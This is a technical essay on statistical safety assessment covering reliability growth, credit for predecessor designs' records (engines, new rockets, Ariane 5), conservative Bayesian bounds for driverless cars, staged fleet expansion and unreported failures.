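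Missing their requirements doesn't by itself show that a growth model predicted wrongly for these systems. The panel generally traced the shortfalls to the earliest stages of testing, when systems were much less reliable than planned. Some had more failures in their first test than planners had expected in the whole programme. Growth makes up for a poor start very slowly. Under Crow's model, a system that starts with twice the planned failure rate needs four times the planned test hours to reach the same target if b is 0.5, and ten times if b is 0.7.

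The panel accepted using growth models to plan tests and, if their assumptions hold, to track progress. It opposed using them to predict future reliability without thorough validation, which it expected would usually show that they cannot predict beyond the very near future. Its main advice was to design for high reliability from the start, as commercial manufacturers do. Fixing problems later can be expensive. After seven years of F-22 fighter production, the Air Force had to budget an unplanned $400 million to fix quality problems and help the aircraft meet its basic reliability requirements.

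## When can the record of an earlier design be counted?

Engineers often change a design so much that regulators treat the result as a new type, even though most of its parts have a long service history. For example, a derivative engine may keep its predecessor's compressor and turbine but have new control software. A regulator who counts all of the predecessor's service hours assumes that the changes made no difference, but ignoring those hours discards most of the available evidence.

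EASA normally requires 50,000 hours for a derivative engine instead of 100,000, but the figure varies with how much the engine has in common with one already used on an ETOPS aeroplane. Assessors compare the rotating machinery, the controls and their logic, the pipes and cables, and the connections to the aeroplane. They may also consider test results and the diversion time the manufacturer wants.

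The FAA has no separate figure for derivatives. When it credits a record on another aeroplane, a significant portion of the hours must still come from the aeroplane awaiting approval. The combined route requires at least 15,000 hours. On this route, the manufacturer can skip the early-ETOPS programme's long series of demonstration flights but must fly a test diversion with one engine stopped and other systems failed.

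EASA's discount is small compared with many predecessors' records. If the older engine ran for a million hours, counting each as a twentieth of an hour would make up the missing 50,000. Neither regulator states such a weight, but statisticians have a standard way to use one.

### Giving the old record a weight

Suppose the predecessor had ten shutdowns in a million hours, and the new engine has had none in 50,000. The new engine's record alone gives a 95% upper limit of 0.060 shutdowns per 1,000 hours. If the assessor treats the two engines as the same type, the limit is 0.016.

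A power prior gives results between these two. The assessor raises the probability of the old record to a power w, between 0 and 1, before combining it with the new record. For k₀ failures in T₀ hours, this gives

[λ^k₀ × e^(−λT₀)]^w = λ^(w × k₀) × e^(−λ × w × T₀)

which is the same as for w × k₀ failures in w × T₀ hours. With a weight of 0.1, ten shutdowns in a million hours count as one in 100,000. Starting from a flat prior and updating the gamma distribution as before, the limits are:

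| Weight | Old record counts as | 95% upper limit per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 1 shutdown in 100,000 hours | 0.032 |
| 0.2 | 2 in 200,000 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 5 in 500,000 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 10 in 1,000,000 | 0.016 |

The starting prior still matters when the weight is low. At a weight of 0.1, starting from a = 0 instead of the flat prior's a = 1 lowers the limit from 0.032 to 0.020. At full weight, the same change hardly affects the limit.

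Even at a weight of 0.1, the old engine's record dominates, supplying two-thirds of the hours. At full weight, the limit would still be just below 0.020 if the new engine had three shutdowns in its 50,000 hours, which is six times its predecessor's rate. An engine as good as its predecessor would have only about a 1% chance of three or more shutdowns in that time.

The new engine's record is too short to show how much weight the old engine's record should get. At the old shutdown rate, an engine has a 61% chance of running 50,000 hours without a shutdown, and at three times that rate it has a 22% chance. The weight therefore has to be based on an engineering comparison, or on how well the records of earlier engines predicted those of their successors.

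Assessors would also do better to weight the earlier design's hours separately for each part of an engine than to apply one weight to the whole engine. As after a repair, those hours are good evidence only about parts that the change cannot affect. The part with the least history may pose the greatest danger, since an error in new control software could stop both engines.

### Estimating how much designs differ

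If there are records for many earlier designs, a hierarchical model can replace the chosen weight with an estimate. It treats the failure rate of each engine type as a draw from a common distribution, usually a gamma distribution, and estimates a and b from the records of all the types. The more similar the failure rates of past types were, the more weight their records get in the estimate for a new type.

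Suppose past types averaged 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours. If their true rates had a standard deviation of 0.002, a would be 25 and b would be 2.5 million hours. The upper limit for a new type with no shutdowns in 50,000 hours would then be 0.013 per 1,000 hours. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a would be 1, b would be 100,000 hours, and the limit would be 0.020.

An assessor with only one predecessor cannot measure how much types differ, so the answer depends on a guess about the spread, much as it did on the weight. The model also assumes that the new type is an ordinary member of the family, which is hard to defend for a radical design.

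### Rockets that have never flown

Launch regulators have to use evidence from earlier designs, because a new rocket has no record and could hurt people on its first flight. The US rules for commercial launches, in the eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, allow an average of at most 0.0001 public casualties per launch. Analysts calculate this average by multiplying the chance of a failure by the average number of casualties a failure would cause. If a failure would cause 0.0005 casualties on average, the launch can go ahead only if the chance of failure is 20% or less.

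One of these rules, 14 CFR 450.131, covers vehicles and stages with fewer than two flights. For these, the operator's estimate must account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". The FAA's draft advisory circular, *Probability of Failure Analysis* (FAA, 2025), explains how to do this. The draft was open for comment until 24 September 2025, and the FAA does not appear to have issued a final version. According to *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026), the government plans a broader overhaul of launch licensing in 2027, so the rules may change before the circular is final.

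Under the draft, an operator first decides which vehicles are similar by comparing their designs, how thoroughly the developers looked for faults before flying, and how experienced and well organised the developers were. A company that expects to learn from early crashes should compare itself with others that did the same, because such companies' first flights fail more often.

The operator can then give each earlier flight a weight from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (equivalent). Minor changes, such as refined guidance software, should not reduce the weight of a vehicle's own past flights, and repairs after a failure usually should not either. A new stage or a new developer can reduce the weight, even to zero. The comparison may also differ between phases of flight. For a winged spacecraft, the record of capsules is relevant to the highest-load period of reentry, but not to the glide that follows.

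The operator must also score each flight, and the FAA defines failure broadly. If a rocket strays outside its normal trajectory but reaches orbit because its payload was light, that counts as a failure, since a heavier payload might have brought it down. Operators may also score partial failures. In the FAA's example, a fuel leak destroys a booster after landing but could have destroyed it during either of two earlier engine burns. Each of those burns can count as half a failure and half a success. If a rocket explodes during its first stage, the later stages get no score because they were never tried.

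### Which flights are similar?

The estimate depends heavily on which flights the operator uses for comparison. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, included only developers with at least five successful launches and counted 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of US launch vehicles, about one in ten. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) reported five failures in 18 launches by experienced developers worldwide, and eight in 11 by developers who had never launched successfully.

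If the true failure probability for experienced developers were 10%, there would be only a 3% chance of five or more failures in 18 launches. The two counts probably differ because they are based on different definitions of a new vehicle. Cross and Vesely counted any existing model with a new engine, a different upper stage or a different set of boosters as new, so their list contains dozens of variants of the Atlas and Delta rockets. Their failure rate of one in ten is a reasonable starting point for another such variant, but it is probably too low for an entirely new rocket.

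The FAA's draft uses a newer set of 67 early flights by new operators, of which 19 failed. It divides them into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. In the group with the most failures, 10 of 14 flights failed (71%). In the other two groups combined, 9 of 53 failed (17%). For the launch in the example above, an operator could go ahead if it compared itself with the 53 flights, but not if it used the 14.

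To test such a division, the FAA calculates a posterior distribution of the failure probability for each group. The distribution for the worst group hardly overlaps with the other two, so that group should be kept separate. The other two overlap so much that there is no good reason to separate them. This is a sensible test, but an operator who tries enough ways of dividing 67 flights will eventually find a group whose failure rate looks low by chance. The FAA also wants a logical reason for each criterion, which should reduce this risk.

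Cross and Vesely count the earlier record of parts with a good history. In their example, an imaginary rocket has new first-stage engines but established solid boosters and upper-stage engines. They treat the established parts as though they had made five flights on the new rocket, which lowers its estimated chance of failure on the first flight from 13.4% to 9.0%.

They would also let a programme that found and corrected every hidden fault before launch count as ten flights, which lowers the estimate to 1.3%. If all 151 flights in their data had deserved that credit, about two would have failed instead of 15. An assessor should therefore be reluctant to give this credit, especially since it depends on faults that nobody has found.

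Under these rules, the company proposes what to count and the regulator decides whether to accept it. The company benefits from giving the earlier record a high weight if that record is good and a low weight if it is bad. The FAA somewhat limits the company's freedom to choose, because its guidance says the predicted failure probability should not normally be lower than the vehicle's own failure frequency. Fixing the weights before the new vehicle flies would also help, since nobody could then choose them to suit the result.

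The draft suggests a check after each failure. The operator should consider reviewing its method if the number of flights since the previous failure is less than

1 / (1.5 × predicted failure probability)

For a predicted probability of 8%, a short gap between failures means eight flights or fewer. If 8% is exactly right, 49% of gaps will be that short, and if the true probability is 16%, 75% will be. A short gap is therefore only weak evidence that the operator counted the records of the wrong vehicles.

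### "At least as good as the old one"

Manufacturers often argue that the old system was safe and the new one is at least as good. Railway engineers call such a new system "globally at least equivalent". A proven-in-use argument is similar, but usually the system stays the same and its surroundings change. IEC 61508 accepts earlier use as evidence only if both the system and its conditions of use are identical.

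Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that this strictness wastes relevant evidence, because a small change seldom makes a system much less reliable. They calculated how much confidence this argument can add, using conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst about anything the assessor has not stated.

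In one example, a driverless car has driven in one city without a fatal accident, and the company wants to use it in another. The company has to show with 95% confidence that the car will have no more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles in the second city. Before any driving, the company is 90% sure, for each city, that the rate is no higher than one per 10 billion miles. Suppose it is also 95% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first.

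The worst case consistent with these beliefs has four possibilities:

| Probability | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | one accident in 10 billion miles | one in 10 billion |
| 5% | just misses the requirement | just misses the requirement |
| 5% | almost perfectly safe | just misses the requirement |
| 5% | an accident every mile | one in 10 billion |

A single safe mile in the first city rules out the last possibility. After A safe miles in the first city and B in the second, the confidence that the second city meets the requirement is

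G / [G + 0.05 × e^(−(A + B)/10⁸) + 0.05 × e^(−B/10⁸)]

where G = 0.85 × e^(−(A + B)/10¹⁰). Solving this for 95% confidence gives the number of safe miles needed in the second city:

| Safe miles in the first city | Safe miles needed in the second |
|---|---|
| None | 75 million |
| 75 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 50 billion | 516 million |

At first, the old record helps a lot because it makes it unlikely that both cities just miss the requirement. But it cannot rule out that the first city is almost perfectly safe and the second is not. This possibility becomes more likely after billions of safe miles, when the first city's accident rate appears to be below one in 10 billion miles. The company then needs more driving in the second city to rule it out.

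No sensible assessor would trust the car less in the second city because it did so well in the first. Salako and colleagues accept that a prior with this effect looks absurd, but nothing the company stated rules it out. To rule it out, the company would have to justify a further belief, such as that the chance of the car being less safe in the second city does not depend on how safe it is in the first. People arguing informally probably make that assumption without noticing.

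The result also depends heavily on how sure the company is that the second city is no worse. If it is 80% sure, the first city's record does not help, however long it is. If it is 99% sure, about 90 million safe miles in the first city are enough, with no driving in the second. The first city's record helps only if the company's confidence that the second city is no worse is higher than its confidence that each city meets the goal of one in 10 billion.

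Salako and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how often similar changes have made things worse. By the rule of three, 99% confidence would require about 300 similar changes, none of which made things worse, and 95% would require about 60. Few manufacturers are likely to have that many comparable cases.

The design itself can sometimes provide better evidence that a new system is no worse than the old one. If engineers add an independent monitor that can also shut down a reactor, the new system should fail only on demands where the old one would have failed too. The monitor could still cause trouble in some unexpected way, but the argument is based on how the system works. It is much harder to be sure that a complete rewrite by a better team is no worse, because even a good development process occasionally produces a bad program.

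### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of software that had worked on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The number never got that large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the conversion failed and the guidance unit shut down.

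The backup unit had failed a fraction of a second earlier because it ran the same software on the same measurements. The main computer then read the guidance unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

The developers had considered this kind of error. They protected four of the seven conversions at risk and left the other three unprotected to save computing time, because they judged that those values could not get too large. They were right about Ariane 4. On Ariane 5, the part of the program that failed did nothing useful after lift-off, but the developers had kept it so that the software would stay the same as on Ariane 4.

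The Ariane 4 record should have been given zero weight for this function, because no number of Ariane 4 flights would have produced the speeds that caused the failure. A general comparison would probably have given the record a high weight, since both the guidance unit and its code had flown successfully many times. The argument that the software was at least as good as before held for the code itself but not for its use on a new trajectory.

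The inquiry board found that the guidance unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and that nobody had tested the unit on that trajectory. Engineers had left the real unit out of the full flight simulations, partly because they considered it already qualified by its use on Ariane 4. A ground test that fed the unit the accelerations expected on Ariane 5 would have revealed the fault.

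## Can trust be extended in stages as safe exposure grows?

Evidence from an earlier design can reduce the exposure a new system needs, but rarely to zero. This is a problem because regulators want a long safe record before they allow wide use, but only wide use can produce that record. In practice, operators start with a few vehicles or aircraft and add more if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call this bootstrapping and calculate how fast a fleet can grow without exceeding a chosen risk of an accident.

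A safe trial alone justifies very little growth in exposure. With the flat prior, a system that has run for t hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another t without failure. Most of the confidence must therefore come from evidence about the design. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the trial results. The assessor states only the one or two prior beliefs that the design evidence can support, and calculates with the worst prior consistent with them.

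### From one belief to a worst case

Suppose engineers have kept a system simple and checked it thoroughly, and an assessor is 90% sure it has no dangerous fault. The assessor has no idea how often such a fault would cause a failure if there were one.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that the worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a single failure rate. Let y be the chance that a system with a given rate survives the first t hours, so y² is its chance of surviving 2t. If the assessor spreads the 10% over several different rates, the average of y² is greater than the square of the average of y. Replacing those rates with a single rate whose y equals that average leaves the chance of surviving t unchanged but lowers the chance of surviving 2t.

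For a single rate, the chance of failing in the second t hours after surviving the first is

0.1 × (y − y²) / (0.9 + 0.1 × y)

The worst fault has an intermediate rate, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound. The slope of this expression is zero when y² + 18y − 9 = 0, which gives y = 0.487 and a rate of 0.72/t. The chance of failure is then 2.6%, compared with 50% for the flat prior.

If P is the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault, the same steps give a worst-case chance of

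(1 − √P) / (1 + √P)

When P is close to one, this is about a quarter of the initial doubt. For longer periods the worst case can be found numerically:

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Worst-case chance of failure in the next t hours | In the next 5t | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 79% | 90% |
| 50% | 17% | 35% | 50% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 6.0% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.58% | 1% |
| Flat prior, for comparison | 50% | 83% | 100% |

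The safe record helps most with predictions about a similar amount of future use. Over an unlimited period, the worst-case chance of failure equals the assessor's initial doubt.

### Starting from a belief about the failure rate

Few people would claim that a driverless car has no dangerous faults, so Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a belief about its rate of fatal accidents instead. Their example is much like the two-city one, but with a single city. The company is 90% sure that the car's fatality rate is no higher than its goal of 1.09 per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for American drivers. It wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as those drivers.

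In the worst prior, the car either exactly meets the goal (90%) or just misses the requirement (10%). With ε for the goal and p for the requirement, the confidence after n miles without a fatality is

0.9 × e^(−εn) / [0.9 × e^(−εn) + 0.1 × e^(−pn)]

This reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles, whereas the rule of three requires 275 million. If the company is only 10% sure that it has met the goal, it needs 476 million miles. The conservative method can therefore require less testing than the standard one, but only if the company can defend a strong prior. The method also cannot support a claim of any rate below the goal, however far the car drives.

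After a fatality, the company needs a further belief, a floor below which the accident rate cannot fall. Zhao and colleagues set it at one per 10¹⁵ miles, since even a car with perfect software could have a tyre burst. The worst prior then puts the 90% at the floor instead of the goal, because a nearly perfect car is the least likely to have had a fatality. By their formula, if a car had a fatality after 69 million miles, the company would need about 1.5 billion more miles without one to regain 95% confidence. With a floor of one per 10¹² miles, it would need about 850 million. Nobody could measure either floor, so the 650-million-mile difference depends on a guess.

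The choice of prior still matters after many fatalities. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after 43 fatalities, the car would need 79 billion miles to support a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers, compared with 6.4 billion with the flat prior.

### Cautious choices that turn out optimistic

A prior that looks pessimistic can give a much more optimistic prediction than the worst prior, which matters if assessors choose one to avoid searching for the worst. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who thinks that, if there is a fault, every failure probability from zero to one is equally likely. A faulty system would then fail half of its demands on average and would almost certainly fail early in a test, so passing the test makes a fault seem very unlikely. With a 90% prior probability of no fault and 1,000 successful demands, the assessor would put the chance of a failure in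 the next 1,000 at one in 18,000, compared with one in 38 under the worst prior.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against finding the worst prior for one question and using it for another. In the first example, the worst prior for predicting survival puts the fault's rate at 0.72/t. An assessor who reused that prior would be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1/t. The worst prior for that question puts the fault's rate just above 0.1/t, which lowers the confidence to 91%.

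Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much an assessment depends on the flat prior's shape. They kept only the probabilities it assigns to three ranges of failure probability, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and looked for the worst prior that matched them. To be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands with the flat prior and 46,861 with the worst one. The difference comes from how the flat prior spreads probability within each range, which few assessors could justify.

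Vague records can also make a system look too good. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that decides whether a driverless car needs to brake. The monitor can brake needlessly or miss a danger. If there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the log records failure types. After one failure of unknown type, enough further success restores the assessor's confidence. But if the failure is recorded as a missed danger, confidence may never recover. This can happen if the assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor practically never misses a danger, because a single miss is then overwhelming evidence of a bad monitor. To avoid this, the assessor has to justify a minimum rate for each kind of mistake.

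### How fast can a fleet grow?

Bishop and colleagues use Strigini and Povyakalo's result to calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much more a fleet can operate before the worst-case risk of an accident reaches a set limit. The horizon is a multiple, k, of all the exposure so far. A larger k requires a higher prior probability that there is no dangerous fault:

| k | Prior needed for a 10% accident risk | For a 5% risk | For a 1% risk |
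|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

With a prior of 92%, a fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months can run for another ten with at most a 5% risk of failure. Its total exposure would then be six times as large, and the operator could repeat the calculation. Seven stages would increase exposure from 1,000 hours to 280 million.

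The total risk across the seven stages cannot exceed 8%, because the 92% chance of having no fault applies to all the stages together. The seven 5% risks would combine to about 30% if they were independent, but each one assumes a fault just rare enough to have stayed hidden until that stage, and no single fault can fit that description at every stage.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total exposure grows with the square of time. Reaching k + 1 times the present exposure therefore takes √(k + 1) times as long as the fleet has already operated, and the horizon in calendar time is

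√(k + 1) − 1

times the period so far. With k = 5, a year of safe operation supports about another year and a half. (The first version of the paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), gives this multiple as 3.58 for k = 10. The later version corrects it to 2.32.)

Sudden expansion shortens the horizon. After five years of steady production, the horizon would be 7.2 years. If the manufacturer then quadrupled production, it would drop to 4.5 years and take three years to recover. In another example, an operator runs five vehicles at a restricted site for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months, so a regulator could use the calculation to set a pace for expansion.

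For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues replace "no fault" with an accident rate of at most one per 100 million kilometres, and assume the company is 80% sure that its cars meet this rate. For a 10% accident risk, k is about 3. One test car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Together they accumulate 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, cars that just met the assumed rate would add only about one percentage point to the risk over 100 vehicle-months, so treating that rate as zero is reasonable for a short trial.

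The first accident is just as likely over a given amount of driving whether a fleet grows slowly or quickly. A fault that causes one accident per million vehicle-hours will take about a million vehicle-hours to cause the first. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running continuously would reach that total in four days, while a fleet of ten would take 11 years. The operator of the smaller fleet has far more time to find the fault before it causes a second accident.

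Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that this reasoning explains how aircraft certification already works. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, whereas a successful aircraft type may make 100 million or more. The tests and the checks on the software can justify only about the first six months of service with a small fleet, and experience from those months then helps to justify the next six. This plausibly explains why certification has worked, but the formal requirement covers the type's whole life, and certification does not require airlines to wait for each stage to finish before adding aircraft.

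### Where does the 90% come from?

The method replaces a whole prior distribution with one number, but somebody still has to justify that number. If the first example should have used 80% instead of 90%, the worst-case chance of failure would be 5.6% instead of 2.6%.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence that a product has no dangerous faults. An organisation may have built a series of similar products that all turned out to be free of such faults, or it may know what proportion of faults its checks usually catch and roughly how many there were to begin with. Most organisations have too few products to use the first source. By the rule of three, an organisation would need about 30 comparable products, all free of dangerous faults, to show with 95% confidence that no more than one in ten has such a fault.

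A long safe life also does not prove that an earlier product had no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore claim only that its failure probability was very low, and work out the worst case from there. This weaker claim limits how far later experience can improve the prediction. If the assessor believes only that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, the worst-case prediction will never be better than that, even after a billion successful demands. Bishop and colleagues expect manufacturers to keep lowering the figure through simulation and further checks, but leave open how well this would work.

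Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a set of software objectives might ever fail because of a fault those objectives should have prevented. They also proposed counting the systems in service that had never failed in this way. Asking experts is easier, but Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can judge such probabilities well, because they see few products and seldom learn the true failure rates. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that the necessary evidence about development methods is not widely available. Until it is, a figure of 90% is best treated as an assumption to vary, especially for software that relies on machine learning.

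### When conditions change or vehicles fail together

The calculation also assumes that the failure probability stays the same between stages. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for vehicles in mines and factories, where operators avoid changing critical software, but makers of consumer cars update their software often. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) raises the same objection to other statistical models of driverless-car safety. A strict assessor would restart the count after every update, and the test fleet described above would have to shrink from nine cars back to one.

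Bishop and colleagues reply that the old exposure still counts if the company can show that no change has made the car less safe, but it is difficult to be sure of that. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In the paper's calculation, 1,000 safe traffic scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer. The two-city formula from the previous section gives a similar figure, about 160, for a car that has already completed 200 summer scenarios. Both calculations discount most of the winter record, even though the car has not changed and the assessor expects the new conditions to be easier.

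Expanding the fleet can change the conditions in which it operates. A single test car cannot sample all the regions where the later fleet will drive. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving for one summer month accumulates as many vehicle-months as one car would in 83 years, but provides no evidence about driving on ice.

Identical vehicles also share their faults, so a faulty map update could cause many accidents on the same day. The confidence horizon limits the chance of any accident, but it does not distinguish one crash from a thousand simultaneous crashes. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that an operator may care more about the number of accidents, and say the method would need to be extended to address this.

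They defend the assumption of independence as a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare. Later work suggests more caution. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, worst-case confidence rises at first as the software passes them, then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes may mean only that each test tends to repeat the result of the one before. Confidence keeps rising in the reactor example in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), where the system may have no faults at all.

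### After the first accident

A single accident caused by the system ends the bootstrapping argument, because it proves the system had a dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early in operation. If a car meets a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, it has only a 0.1% chance of having one in its first 100,000, so an accident that early is a strong warning. After 10 million kilometres the chance is 10%, and after 70 million it is 50%. A large fleet of acceptably safe cars will therefore have an accident eventually, and the operator cannot use the method to decide whether to continue.

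Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper partly fills this gap by allowing for failures in the record. It shows that after a failure, the worst-case chance of future success is zero unless the assessor has evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. With such evidence, confidence can recover. In their example with the flat prior's three ranges, one failure raises the total number of demands needed from 46,861 to 52,320. That calculation assumes nobody changes the software after the failure, but a car manufacturer would almost certainly try to fix it.

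## What if failures are missed or not reported?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the failure count is correct. If some failures go unrecorded, a fleet will look safer than it is, and its operator may keep adding vehicles after an accident that should have ended the bootstrapping argument.

### Correcting the estimate

The detection probability, q, is the chance that a failure which occurs is noticed, classed as a failure and reported. If every failure has the same chance of being recorded, independently of the others, recorded failures follow a Poisson model with rate qλ instead of λ. An assessor therefore has to divide the recorded rate by q to estimate the true one. With no recorded failures, the 95% upper limit comes from

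e^(−qλT) = 0.05

λ ≈ 3.0 / (qT)

If an engine type has no recorded shutdowns in 100,000 hours, the 95% upper limit on its shutdown rate is 0.03 per 1,000 hours if every shutdown is recorded, and 0.06 if only half are. The risk of two independent shutdowns depends on the square of the rate, so if only half are recorded, that risk is four times as high as a calculation from the record alone would give.

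More exposure does not remove this error, and it can make a wrong decision more likely. Suppose an engine has a true rate of 0.03 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, above the FAA's limit of 0.02 for 180-minute diversions. If only 60% of its shutdowns are recorded, the recorded rate will settle at 0.018, just inside the limit. The engine's chance of passing then rises from 70% after 250,000 hours to 80% after 2.5 million and 99% after 25 million. With complete records, its chance would fall from 24% after 250,000 hours to 0.1% after 2.5 million.

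Usually q is uncertain too, and using its average value gives too low a limit. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that q is 0.9, but thinks it may be only 0.1. The average is 0.82, which would give a limit of 3.7/T. Averaging the chance of an empty record over the two possibilities gives

0.9 × e^(−0.9λT) + 0.1 × e^(−0.1λT) = 0.05

and the solution is 7.2/T, nearly twice as high. For an assessor who considers all values of q from zero to one equally likely, the limit is 20/T. If there is a 5% chance that the recording system doesn't work at all, there is no 95% limit, because the chance of an empty record never falls below 5%, however high the failure rate.

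### How failures drop out of the record

Some failures go unnoticed because nobody has needed the part that failed. According to Aviación al Día, American Airlines flew an aircraft for 877 days with an evacuation slide that did not work. The airline said it found the fault through a maintenance programme that deploys slides on purpose, and reported it immediately. Until then, anyone counting slide failures would have treated those 877 days as failure-free service.

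Crews notice other events that do not count as failures, such as the automatic engine relights and losses of thrust that EASA leaves out of the shutdown rate. Airlines must still report these events to the authority, along with engine failures before take-off decision speed or after touchdown. EASA's database for assessing an engine type also includes available data on engines that pilots throttled back. The regulator can therefore learn about events that don't raise the shutdown rate.

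An engine shutdown rate can miss problems because crews can sometimes leave an engine idling instead of shutting it down, for example when a warning light suggests metal particles in the oil. An idling engine still supplies electricity and cabin pressure, and the flight can often continue as planned. Defense Daily pointed out that idling also avoids a "hit" on the shutdown statistics but could lead to a more violent engine failure. It suggested tracking another rate that includes idled engines. If a fleet had five shutdowns in 250,000 hours and crews idled four more engines, the shutdown rate would be 0.020 per 1,000 hours and the combined rate 0.036. The combined rate probably overstates the danger somewhat, since a crew that lost its other engine could try to use the idling one.

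The exposure can be wrong as well. If a fleet has flown only half the recorded hours, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, just as it does when half the failures are missing. Published crash rates for the 737 MAX implied flight totals that differed more than threefold. An assessor can also divide failures from one group of aircraft by the hours of another. The FAA's defect reports come only from US operators, so dividing them by the world fleet's hours would give far too low a rate.

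### Audits of airline defect reports

US airlines must report certain defects to the FAA, including engine shutdowns and landing gear problems. *Changes Needed in FAA's Service Difficulty Reporting Program* (1991), by Congress's audit office, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), compared the reports from ten airlines that flew the Boeing 727. In 1988, one airline submitted less than one report per aircraft and another more than six.

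The second airline may have had worse aircraft, but airline officials blamed the difference on vague rules and fear that the public would see the reports. If all the 727s had defects equally often, the airline with the fewest reports recorded less than a sixth of its reportable defects, even if the airline with the most reports recorded all of its own.

One case gives a more direct measurement of q. In 1990, the skin separated from the underlying structure on the wing slats of eight Boeing 767s. The airlines told Boeing about all eight cases. Three of the aircraft belonged to US airlines, and only one of those three cases reached the FAA's defect system. That suggests a q of one third, but with only three cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 91%. Boeing had passed all eight cases to the FAA before the single defect report reached the agency's engineers.

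Reports can also omit information that an assessor needs. Of almost 24,000 reports that scheduled airlines submitted in 1987–89, 41% did not give the relevant part number. An engineer estimating the failure rate of a particular pump could have missed two-fifths of its failures even if the airlines had reported them all.

Reporting delays have a similar effect. Reports took about six weeks to become available to analysts, so a count for the latest 12 months would have missed about 12% of them. For a fleet only three months into service, the count would have missed nearly half. Engine shutdowns probably reached the FAA faster, since manufacturers told the agency about a May 1989 shutdown on the day it happened.

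These figures are old, but the system still exists. FAA's *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024) says the system is meant to collect reports of defects that "endangered or could endanger" an aircraft's safe operation, which leaves some room for judgement about what to report. SecurityBrief US describes a recent analysis in which United had 247 reports that mentioned smoke, Delta 91 and American 74. It warns against ranking the airlines by these totals, because their fleets and reporting practices differ and several reports can concern the same event. A failure rate estimated from the number of reports can therefore be too high because of duplicates or too low because of unreported failures.

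### Road crashes that never reach the police

The best measurements of underreporting come from roads, where minor crashes are common enough to study. For its *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015), the US road safety agency NHTSA phoned households in 2009 and 2010 and collected details of 2,299 crashes from the previous 12 months. After weighting, about 30% of the crashes had not been reported to the police, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 1981.

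The true share of unreported crashes is probably higher than 30%. The response rate for the crash interviews was only 15%, and the researchers did not check whether police reports existed. In the 1981 survey, researchers did check, and they could not find reports for about half of the crashes that people said had been reported. Some of those reports may have existed in poorly kept files, but if none did, only about a quarter of the crashes in 1981 had a police report.

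Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, combined the survey with police data and insurance claims. The insurance records showed many more damaged vehicles than the survey did. Their estimates for 2019 are:

| Type of crash | Share missing from police reports | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 59.7% | 0.40 |
| Injury | 31.9% | 0.68 |
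| Fatal | 0% | 1 |
| All | 53.2% | 0.47 |

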